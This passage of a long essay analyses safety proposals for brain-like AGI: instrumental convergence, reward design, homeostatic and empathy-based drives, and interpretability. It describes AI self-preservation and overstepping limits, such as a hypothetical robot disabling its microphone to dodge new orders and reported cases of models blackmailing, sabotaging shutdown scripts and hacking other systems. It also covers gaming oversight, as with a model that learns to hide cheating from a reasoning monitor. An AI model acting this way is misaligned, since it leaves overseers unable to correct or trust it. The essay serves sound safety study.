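A commenter on the review suggests that the Judge could be a large neural network that recognises good plans without having goals. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the Judge must be simple, and developers of language models already train networks to score answers. But someone has to provide the examples of good and bad plans, and Byrnes doesn't know what they should be. Gao and his colleagues studied a judge of this kind, which failed when another model optimised hard against it.

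Hawkins's safeguards run into a related problem. Suppose engineers add a program that blocks a machine's attempts to copy its own code. Byrnes thinks this would be worth doing, especially while the machine was still learning and might do something dangerous by accident. But if a highly intelligent machine had a reason to copy itself, it would look for a way around the block, and the blocking program would be far less intelligent than the machine. An emergency brake works well in a car because nothing else in the car works against it. A very capable machine would have to want to keep its safeguards, so the designers would still have to get its motives right.

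### The coffee robot

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping its present goals. If the thesis is right, a machine might try to copy itself even though nobody gave it that goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

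Byrnes works through a version of this example using Hawkins's own scheme. The artificial cortex predicts what each plan will lead to, and the Judge scores the prediction. Suppose the Judge gives 1 point if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. A plan's score is then the probability that it will produce the coffee. The owner is walking over to tell the robot to fetch tea instead, and the robot knows this. (The probabilities here are invented.)

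If the robot listens, it will accept the new order and fetch tea. It will then fetch coffee only if the owner changes their mind again, so the plan scores perhaps 0.02. If the robot switches off its microphone and carries on, the owner might still catch it, but it has a 90% chance of fetching the coffee. The Judge has not yet received the new order, so it scores both plans by the old rule, and the robot switches off its microphone. Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that accepts our first request and ignores the rest, but this robot ignores the new order even though nobody designed it to.

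The incentive is weaker if the robot has no particular reason to expect a new order. Suppose there is a 5% chance of one, and the robot succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interrupts it. Keeping the microphone on scores

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.9035

Switching the microphone off scores 0.95, so the robot still has an incentive to do it. But if the robot bumps into people more often without the microphone and succeeds only 90% of the time, keeping it on is slightly better. A small practical drawback can therefore outweigh the incentive when interruptions are rare.

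Russell made the same basic argument in an online debate with LeCun and Zador after their article appeared. He said a coffee-fetching agent would disable a person who might switch it off, even if it had no survival instinct or desire for power. LeCun replied that only a very incompetent designer would leave safeguards out of such a machine's objective, and that designers could add terms to it when they saw bad behaviour they had not foreseen.

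If the designers follow LeCun's advice and subtract a point for disobeying an order, the plan to ignore the owner scores 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, and the robot obeys. But if the Judge checks only whether the robot obeys the orders it has heard, the robot can avoid the penalty by switching off its microphone. If the designers penalize that too, the robot might run a noisy coffee grinder whenever the owner comes near. The designers could correct each fault after seeing it, as LeCun says, but only if the robot let them. A robot whose only goal is coffee has the same reason to prevent changes to its Judge as it has to avoid hearing an order for tea.

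### How far instrumental convergence reaches

Byrnes limits the argument to machines that care about what happens in the future, as the robot cares about whether the coffee will arrive. A machine could instead care about what it is doing now. If the Judge gave a very low score to the thought of deceiving the owner, the robot would reject that plan even if doing so meant losing the coffee. People who dislike lying often behave this way, and don't usually tell one lie to prevent two others. But a machine with no preferences about the future would be no use for building a colony on Mars. Designers would probably have to combine the two kinds of preference, and the machine's behaviour would depend on which was stronger when they conflicted.

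The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a more general criticism in *Instrumental Divergence*. Using decision theory, he finds that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve its present desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later. But he finds no general tendency towards the other sub-goals on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and gaining resources.

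A machine that ranks outcomes at random is more likely to favour staying on if doing so gives it more outcomes to choose from. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the machine choose among three others. There is a 75% chance that its favourite will be one of those three. If staying on leads to only one outcome, the chance that the machine favours it is 50%, so the machine has no tendency towards survival. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

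His argument is a good reason to distrust claims about what almost any goal would lead a machine to do. It is less reassuring about particular machines, because nobody will choose their goals at random. Companies will want machines that complete long and difficult projects, and most of these are easier for a machine that stays switched on and has plenty of resources. But the designers who choose the goals can also set limits.

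One kind of limit, giving the robot a modest goal, reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A robot whose goal is one cup of coffee by noon has no reason to resist being switched off in the afternoon. Designers might also tell it to stop searching once it finds a plan with at least a 90% chance of success. When a new order is unlikely, keeping the microphone on scores 0.9035, so the robot might accept that plan if it considered it first. But when the owner is already on the way to order tea, listening scores only 0.02, and the plan that meets the threshold is to switch the microphone off.

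Russell prefers to make the machine uncertain about its goal. In 2016 he and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, analysed a robot designed to satisfy a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. If the robot estimates only a 30% chance that its owner wants coffee, ignoring the owner and fetching coffee satisfies the owner 30% of the time. Listening does much better, so the robot treats a new order as useful information rather than an obstacle.

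This solution depends on how sure the robot is. Suppose it is 99% certain that the owner wants coffee and not tea, and it believes that people ask for the wrong drink 5% of the time. When it hears an order for tea, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the owner really wants tea:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.16

The robot brings coffee. This is helpful if its 99% confidence was justified, but if the designers gave it a poor model of what people want, it will overrule people just as confidently. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, has shown that such mistakes can remove the robot's reason to accept being switched off.

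### A cortex with no reward

Engineers could avoid these difficulties by leaving out the Judge. The machine would learn to predict the world and answer questions about it, and people would decide what to do with the answers. Kjell Jørgen Hole, a Norwegian computer scientist, has developed Hawkins's argument into a design for such a tool, with an artificial neocortex but no counterpart to the hypothalamus or amygdala. Its two permanent goals are to learn about the world and to answer users' questions, and it asks people what they prefer when it needs to know.

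Hole argues that the neocortex can't produce goals because goals require emotions, which come from deeper in the brain. He bases this partly on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients who had lost much of their emotion through brain damage. They could still reason well in tests, but they made disastrous decisions or couldn't decide at all. This supports the claim that a cortex without emotion would lack goals, but it also suggests that such a cortex might not be very useful.

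The design is not entirely free of drives either. The tool needs artificial curiosity to decide what to study, a rule for giving up on questions it can't answer, and control of sensors and limbs while it learns. Hole says the steps it takes to reach an answer are not lasting goals of its own. That may be true of a short calculation, but for a question that takes months of experiments, the tool would need something to keep it working on the right steps, and that would be hard to distinguish from a goal.

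Byrnes was enthusiastic about reward-free tools for a month or two, but he now doubts that they would be capable enough to matter. He still doesn't want to discourage people from studying them. A cortex that learns only by prediction discards ideas that prove false, but some predictions cause what they predict. If the cortex is connected to an arm, the prediction "I will move my arm" comes true whether or not moving the arm is sensible. Byrnes thinks the same goes for predictions about one's own thoughts. A person stuck on a problem might predict that they will try a simpler case or keep staring at the page, and either prediction can fulfil itself. The person can't use prediction error to learn which habit is better, just as the rat in the dark room couldn't use it to decide whether to leave. Byrnes thinks the brain uses reward to learn which ways of thinking work.

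Language models offer some evidence on this. They acquire much of their ability by predicting text, and can often answer questions without further training. They can also copy ways of reasoning from the people who wrote the text, which a cortex learning from its own experience could not do. But reward greatly improves their performance on hard problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained to predict text and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. Its success rate on a difficult mathematics competition, with one attempt at each problem, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Yang Yue and colleagues later found that models without this extra training could solve as many problems as models with it, or more, if they had hundreds of attempts at each. The models could already produce good lines of reasoning, and reward taught them which to use. Byrnes thinks reward does a similar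 job in the brain.

A reward-free tool would not be completely safe even if it worked. If people trust its forecasts and it predicts that a bank will fail, customers could withdraw their money and cause the failure, making the forecast correct. This could happen even if the tool had no goal of causing the failure, because training for accuracy does not discourage such forecasts. People might also turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step and automatically carrying out the answer. Byrnes expects strong pressure to do something like this because people want robots and other machines that act for them.

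### George, Byrnes and the order of research

In a 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us*, George explained why he was not worried. He imagined a robot that is told to dry up some spilled water and goes on to dry up the oceans. He thought a robot clever enough to find a way to do this would very likely also be clever enough to understand why it would be a problem. He also expected general intelligence to arrive slowly, through visible steps that people would share and celebrate.

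The robot's understanding would not be enough, because it could know that people need the oceans and still care only about dryness. George's claim that progress will be slow is more important. He returned to it in an interview on the podcast The Trajectory, *Dileep George - Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, where he said that he was building AI to serve humanity and that people would notice problems as they arose and adapt.

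Byrnes replied in 2024 with an essay addressed to George. They agree that the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, that this algorithm could be the key to general intelligence, and that LLMs are the wrong kind of system. But George wants to find the algorithm, while Byrnes wants researchers to first work out how to give such a machine good motives.

His main reason is that slow progress may not give much warning. Few AI researchers, and hardly any politicians, follow George's work. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep getting little attention from them until it clearly outperforms LLMs, which might leave only a couple of years, or no time at all, before it could escape human control. He also thinks a brain-like machine might need only months to reach adult competence, because many copies could learn from different experiences at once and then combine what they learned.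 The machine might also hide its intentions until it thinks it can win, as people planning a coup usually do.

Byrnes also doubts that AI would remain a tool, even if most people wanted it to. An entrepreneur might ask an AI for advice and make the decisions personally, but a rival could let thousands of AIs each run a business. Anyone who insisted on understanding every decision would slow the AIs down and lose to competitors who didn't. People could easily evade laws against AI-run companies by hiring someone to sign the papers.

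These arguments show that George's optimism needs more support than he gave it, but not that warning will come too late. Byrnes acknowledges that his estimates of the time available are guesses about algorithms nobody has found. George could also reply that engineers will understand a machine's motives better once they have a working one to study. Byrnes answers that the details of the cortex's algorithm will barely help, because motives depend mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which researchers can study now. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* still treats designing the reward function as an unsolved problem, and Byrnes doesn't think recent progress in AI has changed this.

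George and Byrnes now both work with Astera. McCaleb says George's programme aims for "safe, efficient and aligned AGI", and suggests that designs based on biology could be more naturally aligned with how people think and perceive. That would make a machine easier to talk to, but people who think and perceive alike can still want very different things. Astera's *AI Safety* is more cautious. It says that a brain-like approach could be much more or much less risky than others, and that finding out could help steer the whole field towards safer designs. That is a reason for Astera to study the risks early, but it doesn't settle whether George's team should look for the algorithm before anyone knows how to choose its motives.

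### What AI agents have done

No one has built a machine with a copied cortex, but AI agents based on language models have no evolutionary history either. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in a fictional company. Many of them blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them, although Anthropic had designed the scene to leave them few other ways to avoid being replaced. That year the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. It sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. In 2026 agents from more than one company went beyond the limits of their tests and broke into other organisations' computers.

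These cases are strong evidence that a system can resist shutdown or break rules to get something done without having evolved, but they don't establish why it does so. The agents learned from human writing, which includes many stories of people and fictional robots fighting to survive, so they may be imitating drives that evolution gave the writers. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more often when told they would never run again, as one would expect if they were imitating human fear. But training also rewards these models for finishing tasks, and a model that is switched off can't finish. Either explanation could account for most of what the agents did, and both may be partly right.

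Hawkins could accept the first explanation and say that a machine that learned from its own senses would not pick up such habits. A much simpler experiment counts against that reply. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind trained programs to walk to a goal on a small grid, where an off-switch stopped them in half of their attempts. A standard reinforcement learner learned to step first on a button that disabled the switch, because this earned it more reward. It had not been trained on stories and had no drive to survive. It also had no concept of an off-switch and learned to disable it by trial and error, so people would have had plenty of chances to notice and correct the behavior. A machine with a good model of the world might work out the same plan before trying it.

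## Proposals for the drives a brain-like system should have

The designers of a brain-like machine have to decide what it should want, because leaving out fear and rivalry is not enough to make it safe. Some researchers would copy the instincts behind human kindness. Others would give the machine needs that, like hunger, can be satisfied. LeCun would fix a set of cost functions in advance and let the machine learn to predict their values. Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences builds networks that react to another agent's distress as if it were their own.

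| Proposal | Built in | Learned | Tests so far | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like social instincts | Compassion and a wish for approval | Whom to care about and what they approve of | None in a machine | It includes spite or status-seeking, or the machine doesn't care about people |
| Homeostasis | Needs with a target level | How to keep each need near its target | Small simulations | The machine guards its supplies, or a sensor misleads it |
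| LeCun's intrinsic cost | A fixed list of costs | A model of the world and a forecast of future costs | The world model, without the full list of costs | The machine lowers a cost in a way nobody intended |
| Brain-inspired empathy | A link between another's distress and its own | What distress looks like and how to relieve it | Simple simulations and robots | The machine avoids the sight of distress instead of helping |

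### Controlled and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to give a machine good motives. For a "controlled" AGI, designers decide what it should try to do, such as obey its user or design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe. They then look for rewards and other methods that will give it that goal. For a "social-instinct" AGI, they copy the innate drives that lead people to be kind, and trust those drives to produce good goals. With the second approach, designers would know less about the machine's exact goals but would better understand how it acquired them.

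In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026), Byrnes recommends working on both AGI with social instincts and controlled AGI. He is more hopeful about social instincts, because kind people exist and there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. But people have mostly been kind among others of roughly equal power, who could reward or punish them. We know much less about how human instincts would work in something far more powerful than everyone around it.

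Either kind of machine needs a reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that hardly anyone studies what it should contain. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably has a few paragraphs on this, and the rest is about how to maximise whatever reward the programmer has chosen.

He uses lying to show why the problem is hard. If the reward function responds only to lies that someone detects, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught. Suppose the machine gains 1 point from a lie and loses 10 if it is caught. Lying then raises its expected score whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%, and a more skilful liar will find more such opportunities.

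The companion essay *Reward Function Design* argues that any reward based only on outward behaviour and its results will eventually teach a capable machine to scheme. Human brains also attach rewards to thoughts. Someone may feel bad about cheating a friend who will never find out, because the thought of hurting the friend is unpleasant. If engineers knew how the brain does this, they might be able to make a machine that dislikes the idea of deceiving people, even when no one is checking.

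### How a simple circuit could respond to a friend's feelings

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in 2024, Byrnes suggests how Thought Assessors could let the hypothalamus respond to a friend's feelings, although it has no concept of a friend. Suppose Ann sees that Zoe is upset:

1. Simple detectors in Ann's brainstem respond to Zoe's face and voice, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". A Thought Assessor learns to predict this signal, so it can later come on when Ann merely thinks about Zoe.
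2. Another Thought Assessor has already learned to recognise displeasure from the way Ann's cortex represents her own feelings. It learns only while she is paying attention to her own body.
3. When the "another person" signal comes on, Ann's attention leaves her own body for a fraction of a second. The part of her cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits her other thoughts, which are about Zoe.
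4. The second Thought Assessor detects displeasure. Because the "another person" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the displeasure as Zoe's.

The steering subsystem also needs to know whether Zoe's displeasure is good or bad news. Byrnes suggests that it keeps one variable for how far Ann regards someone as a friend or an enemy, and uses her level of arousal to measure how much is at stake. In a much simplified form,

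reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose the importance is 1 and Zoe's apparent pleasure is −1. If Zoe is a friend, with a friendliness of 1, Ann's reward is −1 and she has a reason to cheer Zoe up. If Zoe is an enemy, with a friendliness of −1, Ann's reward is 1 and she enjoys Zoe's misery. If Zoe is Ann's boss, the importance might be 2, which would double Ann's reward in either case.

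Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly when someone looks at Ann or speaks to her, and that person is usually thinking about her then. Ann therefore learns to want people to feel good about her. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces helpfulness and respect for social norms to this drive. He adds that imagining a friend's approval brings a little of the same reward, which could explain why people take pride in good behaviour that nobody sees.

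This proposal is ingenious, but nobody has tested it as a whole or built it into a machine. Byrnes is sure about the innate detectors and the Thought Assessors, and much less sure about the particular social circuits. Nobody has identified the neurons that would represent friends and enemies. Rats will free other rats from a trap, but Byrnes admits they might do so for a simpler reason, such as an innate liking for the sound of a happy rat.

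A machine with these instincts would also need suitable experience. A loving family would not be enough without the instincts, as people have found when they tried to raise wolves or chimpanzees like children. Byrnes thinks that raising a machine with the instincts in a loving family would probably work, but slowly. A machine that ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain could go through 20 years of experience in about a week, but not if it had to keep waiting for people to answer. He suggests that it could instead learn mainly from videos, labeled to show whom it should admire, though he doesn't know whether this would work.

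### Needs with a set point

A machine rewarded for raising a share price always has a reason to raise it further. Hunger, by contrast, stops once an animal has eaten enough. It is part of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a target level, or set point.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined homeostasis with reinforcement learning. They define an animal's drive as its distance from its set points:

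D(H) = (Σ |h*_i − h_i|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h_i is the current level of one variable, h*_i is its set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive, or D before the outcome minus D after it.

If n = 4 and m = 2, a rat that is three units short of food and needs nothing else has a drive equal to the square root of 3⁴, which is 9. A seed worth one unit reduces the drive to 4, so the reward is 5. The next two seeds bring rewards of 3 and 1. A fourth would take the rat past its set point and bring a reward of −1, so the rat does better to stop. If the rat also starts three units short of water, the reward for the first seed falls from 5 to about 2.9. The model therefore explains why a very thirsty animal is less interested in food.

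Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that values early rewards more than late ones can maximise its rewards only by keeping its deviations from the set points as small as possible over time. Such an animal should also learn to act before a need arises. In an earlier experiment, researchers repeatedly gave animals a cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop disappeared over eight days. When the researchers gave the cue alone, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had learned to prepare. Simulated agents that followed the theory learned to do the same.

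The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made a broader case for homeostatic machines in 2019. They proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that damage would matter to the robot. They argued that a vulnerable robot would have a reason to care about the results of its actions, and might develop something like feelings. They would link its feelings to those of others so that it behaved well towards them.

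Naoto Yoshida and Man tested part of this idea in 2024. They trained simulated agents to look after their own bodily needs in three simple environments where one agent could help another. The agents learned to help only when a partner's distress also worsened their own condition. Those that could only observe the partner's needs did not learn to help. This fits Byrnes's claim that sociopaths can understand other people's feelings without caring about them.

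Most tests of homeostatic agents have been on a small scale. Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 simulated agents 30 units from their set point and found that none strayed more than 61 units from it in 1,500 steps. But the agents' environment was just a line that they could move up or down. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the idea to agents that use neural networks, but the behaviour it models is eating.

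In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues asked language models to keep quantities near a target in long text simulations. The models often began well, then started to maximise a single quantity without limit and usually did not recover. This shows that telling a model the target does not reliably make it stop there. The result is weaker evidence about machines that have learned from homeostatic rewards, because these models got their targets from instructions rather than training.

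Even a well-trained homeostatic machine could be dangerous, because a set point limits how much of something the machine seeks at any one time but not what it might do to secure it. An animal that has eaten enough may still store food for the winter, and a machine that must keep its battery at 80% has a reason to protect its charger for as long as it expects to need it. If a flat battery counts as a deviation from the set point, the machine also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off and letting the battery run down.

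The machine could also produce the right sensor readings without meeting the need they are meant to measure. Keramati and Gutkin think animals estimate the value of food from its taste and smell, which would explain why they like saccharin even though it has no calories. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to work for water that reached their mouths, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. A robot whose designers measured people's wellbeing by their smiles might similarly learn to make people smile without improving their wellbeing.

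### LeCun's fixed costs and trained critic

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine that uses a model of the world to find the plan with the lowest cost. Part of this cost, the intrinsic cost, works like pain and hunger. Programmers write it, and learning cannot change it. A separate network, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs by comparing remembered situations with the costs that followed them.

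The machine needs a critic because it can simulate only a short way ahead. Suppose a robot with a low battery can keep working or go to its charger. Over the next minute, working has an intrinsic cost of 1 and going to the charger a cost of 3. The critic has learned that the later cost will be about 10 for a robot with an almost empty battery and about 1 for a robot at its charger. The totals are 11 for working and 4 for charging, so the robot goes to its charger.

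LeCun's design resembles Byrnes's account of the brain, with the intrinsic cost in place of the steering subsystem and the critic in place of a Thought Assessor. The two men disagree about how hard it is to write the list of costs. LeCun suggested giving a robot lower costs when it explores, interacts with people or sees that people nearby are happy. In 2025 he named empathy and submission to humans among the drives he would build in.

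Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis "cursory and flawed", but credits him with having a proposal at all. A robot with a drive to see happy people might drug them. Designers could penalise drugging people, but they would have to specify what counts as a drug and as consent in terms a fixed program could recognise. "Submission" is no easier to specify, as the example of the coffee robot's microphone shows.

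A fixed cost doesn't guarantee fixed motives either, because the machine also relies on what the critic has learned. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate reward function would favour the drug, but their learned values lead them to avoid it. Some people with an alcohol problem even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect alters their reward function. A machine might decide to alter its intrinsic cost for similar reasons. LeCun's design also includes a "configurator" that adjusts how much weight each cost receives, and he leaves open how it would learn to do this.

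In 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta tested part of his design with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used the model to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. The system chose actions solely by how closely the predicted result matched a picture of the goal, so the experiment tested the world model but not LeCun's proposed drives.

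### Empathy in simulated agents

Zeng's group has gone further in building empathy into working systems. In 2022 Hui Feng, Zeng and Enmeng Lu gave simulated agents an artificial pain signal and a network of spiking neurons. When an agent receives the pain signal, its network learns to link the signal to the outward signs that go with it. When the agent later sees those signs in a companion, some of the same neurons become active, while other neurons track which agent is in pain. The researchers used this mechanism to make one agent rescue another.

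In 2024 Feifei Zhao and colleagues in the same group connected empathy to an artificial dopamine signal, so that relieving a companion's distress became rewarding. They tested the model in two-agent rescues, games with more agents and interactions between robots. Agents with more empathy were more likely to help others even when doing so left them worse off.

The group has also worked on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want or feel. Haibo Tong and colleagues based one test on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their simulated agent had its own task and normally had to avoid breaking things. It used its model of another agent's situation to recognise when rescuing that agent mattered more.

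These experiments show that a machine can learn to help without a separate reward for each helpful act. However, the researchers designed the situations and decided what distress would look like. Real people hide pain, exaggerate it and sometimes choose it, as runners do. A machine would have to understand this for its empathy to be very useful, and it would also have to respect people who didn't want its help.

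An agent that helps others in order to end its own discomfort might find it easier to avoid them. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. Someone may pick up a single piece, but if there is a huge pile, they are more likely to walk to another part of the park. People sometimes avoid a miserable friend for the same reason. Zeng's group could test for this by letting an agent block its view of its companion and measuring how often it still helped.

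### What a copy of human instincts might include

People with normal social instincts are often jealous, vain or cruel. The drive for approval that makes people helpful also makes them claim credit, hide mistakes and flatter others. Byrnes would like to remove rage and the desire for power, and thinks the social instincts are at least partly separable. In the simplified formula, designers could remove spite by never letting friendliness fall below zero. But a machine without an "enemy" setting would feel nothing for people it would otherwise have hated, and might be less willing to stand up to wrongdoers. Byrnes calls the situation "a bit of a mess" and expects such changes to have side effects.

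Favouring one's own group may be harder to remove. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats would free a trapped stranger if they had lived with others of its strain, but not if its strain was unfamiliar. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. A machine that spent most of its time with other machines might similarly come to favour them. Byrnes warns of an AI that cares about other AIs but not about people.

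A partial copy of human social instincts would make all this less predictable. Byrnes thinks researchers may realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. The missing parts might include whatever normally keeps jealousy or anger within limits. Mistakes could also have worse results in a machine with social instincts than in one that only designs solar cells. If a fault reversed the machine's friendliness, it would want the people it should care about to suffer.

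Engineers made that kind of mistake at OpenAI in 2019, when a bug reversed the sign of a reward while a language model was training overnight. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce it constantly. The engineers noticed in the morning and fixed the bug. They might not catch such a bug in time if the machine had already begun to act in the world and could hide its goals.

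Companies could also undo good design on purpose. Byrnes expects competition to favour selfish machines with social instincts over generous ones. A company whose AI refuses to ruin a rival may lose business to one whose AI will do it.

### Machines that might suffer

Several of these proposals would build in something like pain. Man and Damasio want their robots to be vulnerable, and Zeng's agents learn empathy from their own pain signal. Nobody has good reason to think that a small network with a variable called "pain" suffers. But a machine that reproduced the way the brain produces pain might suffer, and a company could run millions of copies of it.

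Byrnes expects any brain-like AGI to be conscious, whatever its drives and even if its designers try to prevent it. If he is right, leaving out social instincts would not avoid the moral problem. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a government ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He worried that people might create suffering on a huge scale before they knew how to recognise it.

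Designers could try to train a machine without punishments. In reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward does not change which plan is best, provided all the plans last equally long. A machine could therefore learn from large and small rewards instead of rewards and penalties. Nobody knows whether this would change how the machine felt, because no accepted theory links the sign of a number in a program to the quality of an experience.

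Many people will probably sympathise with machines before anyone settles these questions. Byrnes points out that some already worry about the welfare of language models, and he expects more to do so when machines have charm and expressive faces. Such sympathy would make it harder to treat a social-instinct machine as an experiment. Its designers might need to stop it, erase what it had learned and start again. If it could suffer or feared its own end, they would have a moral reason not to.

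## Inspecting and correcting a system that never stops learning

Before designers can correct a machine, they have to find out what it has learned and what goals it has. This is hard with LLMs because their knowledge is spread across billions of unlabelled connections. McCaleb lists explaining AI decisions among the problems that brain-based designs could help solve. Some brain-inspired systems do look easier to interpret, because they store what they have learned as objects, places and degrees of belief.

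### What people can read in AXIOM and Monty

*AXIOM* includes pictures of what its game-playing system predicts. For the game Impact, Heins and his colleagues drew one of the system's plans as coloured blobs moving across the screen over the next 32 steps. They also mapped where the system predicted it would gain or lose points. It predicted losses at the bottom of the screen, where the ball goes when the player misses it, and anyone who knew the rules could check that at a glance. The system also calculates a plan's expected reward separately from its information gain, so an observer could tell whether it made a move to win points or to learn something.

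The researchers could correct AXIOM because they knew what its parts did. AXIOM normally treated objects as new when their colours changed, and its score fell. When the researchers made its identity model ignore colour, AXIOM matched the recoloured objects to the old ones by shape and its score recovered. Few neural networks have a part that people can adjust so precisely, but this fix worked only because the researchers knew what kind of change was coming.

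Monty's running scores for its guesses are also easy to inspect. Leadholm and colleagues plotted them for three objects while Monty explored a mug. The scores started out roughly equal, then fell for every object except the mug. An engineer could also see which point Monty planned to visit next. If it mistook the mug for a bowl, the engineer could look for the observation that had raised the bowl's score.

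This clarity may not last as the systems grow. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) write in *The Thousand Brains Project* that they simplified parts of Monty to make it easier to visualise and debug, for instance by modelling objects as explicit three-dimensional graphs. They say later versions may replace such parts with neural components that are more powerful but "more inscrutable".

People also supplied the names of the objects in Monty's tests. If Monty learned without labels, as its designers want, it might list a stapler only as object 412. A person could still recognise the stapler from a picture of its stored points. But Hawkins thinks reference frames can also represent politics, and few people would recognise a tax policy from such a picture. AXIOM's blobs are easy to read partly because its designers wrote games made of plain shapes and chose the assumptions it uses to interpret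 them. If future versions discover their own assumptions, people may not find them natural.

Inspecting AXIOM and Monty also reveals more about their beliefs than their motives. AXIOM plays for points and Monty names objects because their designers set those goals, so there are few motives to discover. A brain-like machine would learn thousands of desires of its own. AXIOM's map of expected gains and losses is a small step towards reading them.

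### Four objections and some replies

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes supports research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, but warns against relying on it. He doubts that people could put everything a machine had learned into words. A charismatic salesperson, for example, uses thousands of small habits that nobody could fully describe. People would also have to check millions of learned entries, which would keep changing as the machine learned. If a company kept pausing its machine to check them, a more careless rival could pull ahead by letting its own machine run.

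Suppose a machine has a million concepts and a person needs ten minutes to understand each. Checking them all would take one person about 83 years of full-time work. If the machine revised 1% of its concepts every day, keeping up would take about 208 people working eight hours a day.

Byrnes calls it a "red herring" to ask whether a brain-like machine would be easier to read than an LLM, because developers would face all four problems either way. This goes a little too far. If a concept took ten seconds to check instead of ten minutes, four people could do the daily work of 208, and pausing would cost the company much less. But a machine that was easier to read would not help with the salesperson's habits if they don't match any concept that people have.

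Software could do some of the checking. Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that only 0% to 35% of units respond to a single concept. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Another language model then labels the features. Researchers can test a label by turning the feature up. When Anthropic did this in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model Claude kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge. If a machine never stopped learning, though, researchers would have to keep updating the list, and training these autoencoders takes a lot of computing power.

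Designers could instead train the machine to report on its own plans. In Byrnes's account of the brain, Thought Assessors learn to turn activity in the cortex into predictions that a simple circuit can use. Designers could add assessors that predict things people care about, such as whether a plan will injure someone or cut off a town's electricity. People would read these predictions without decoding the thoughts behind them. The assessors could keep learning as the cortex changed, which partly answers the objection that any inspection would soon be out of date.

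These reports would be only as accurate as the records used to train the assessor. If nobody discovers that a plan deceived someone, the assessor learns to treat similar plans as honest. Rewarding the machine for reassuring reports could make this worse. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to read another's written reasoning on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning caught far more cheating than watching actions alone. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Reports are therefore most useful if designers don't train the machine to make them look good, though this is hard to avoid when a report shows something they want to fix.

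### When a test goes out of date

Developers usually test an LLM before releasing it and then freeze its connections, so the model people use is the one that passed. Clay and colleagues want Monty to learn all the time, but they switch learning off during evaluation to measure its performance in a controlled way, so its published scores are for a system that isn't learning. The difference between the tested system and one that keeps learning matters little when the task is to recognise mugs, but it would matter more if the machine's values could change.

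Suppose a brain-like machine sells used cars. Telling a buyer about a fault earns it 1 point on average, because some buyers then walk away. Hiding the fault earns it 3 points if no one catches it and −5 if someone does. Before release, inspectors catch it every time. It learns to value honesty at 1 and hiding faults at −5, so it passes every test.

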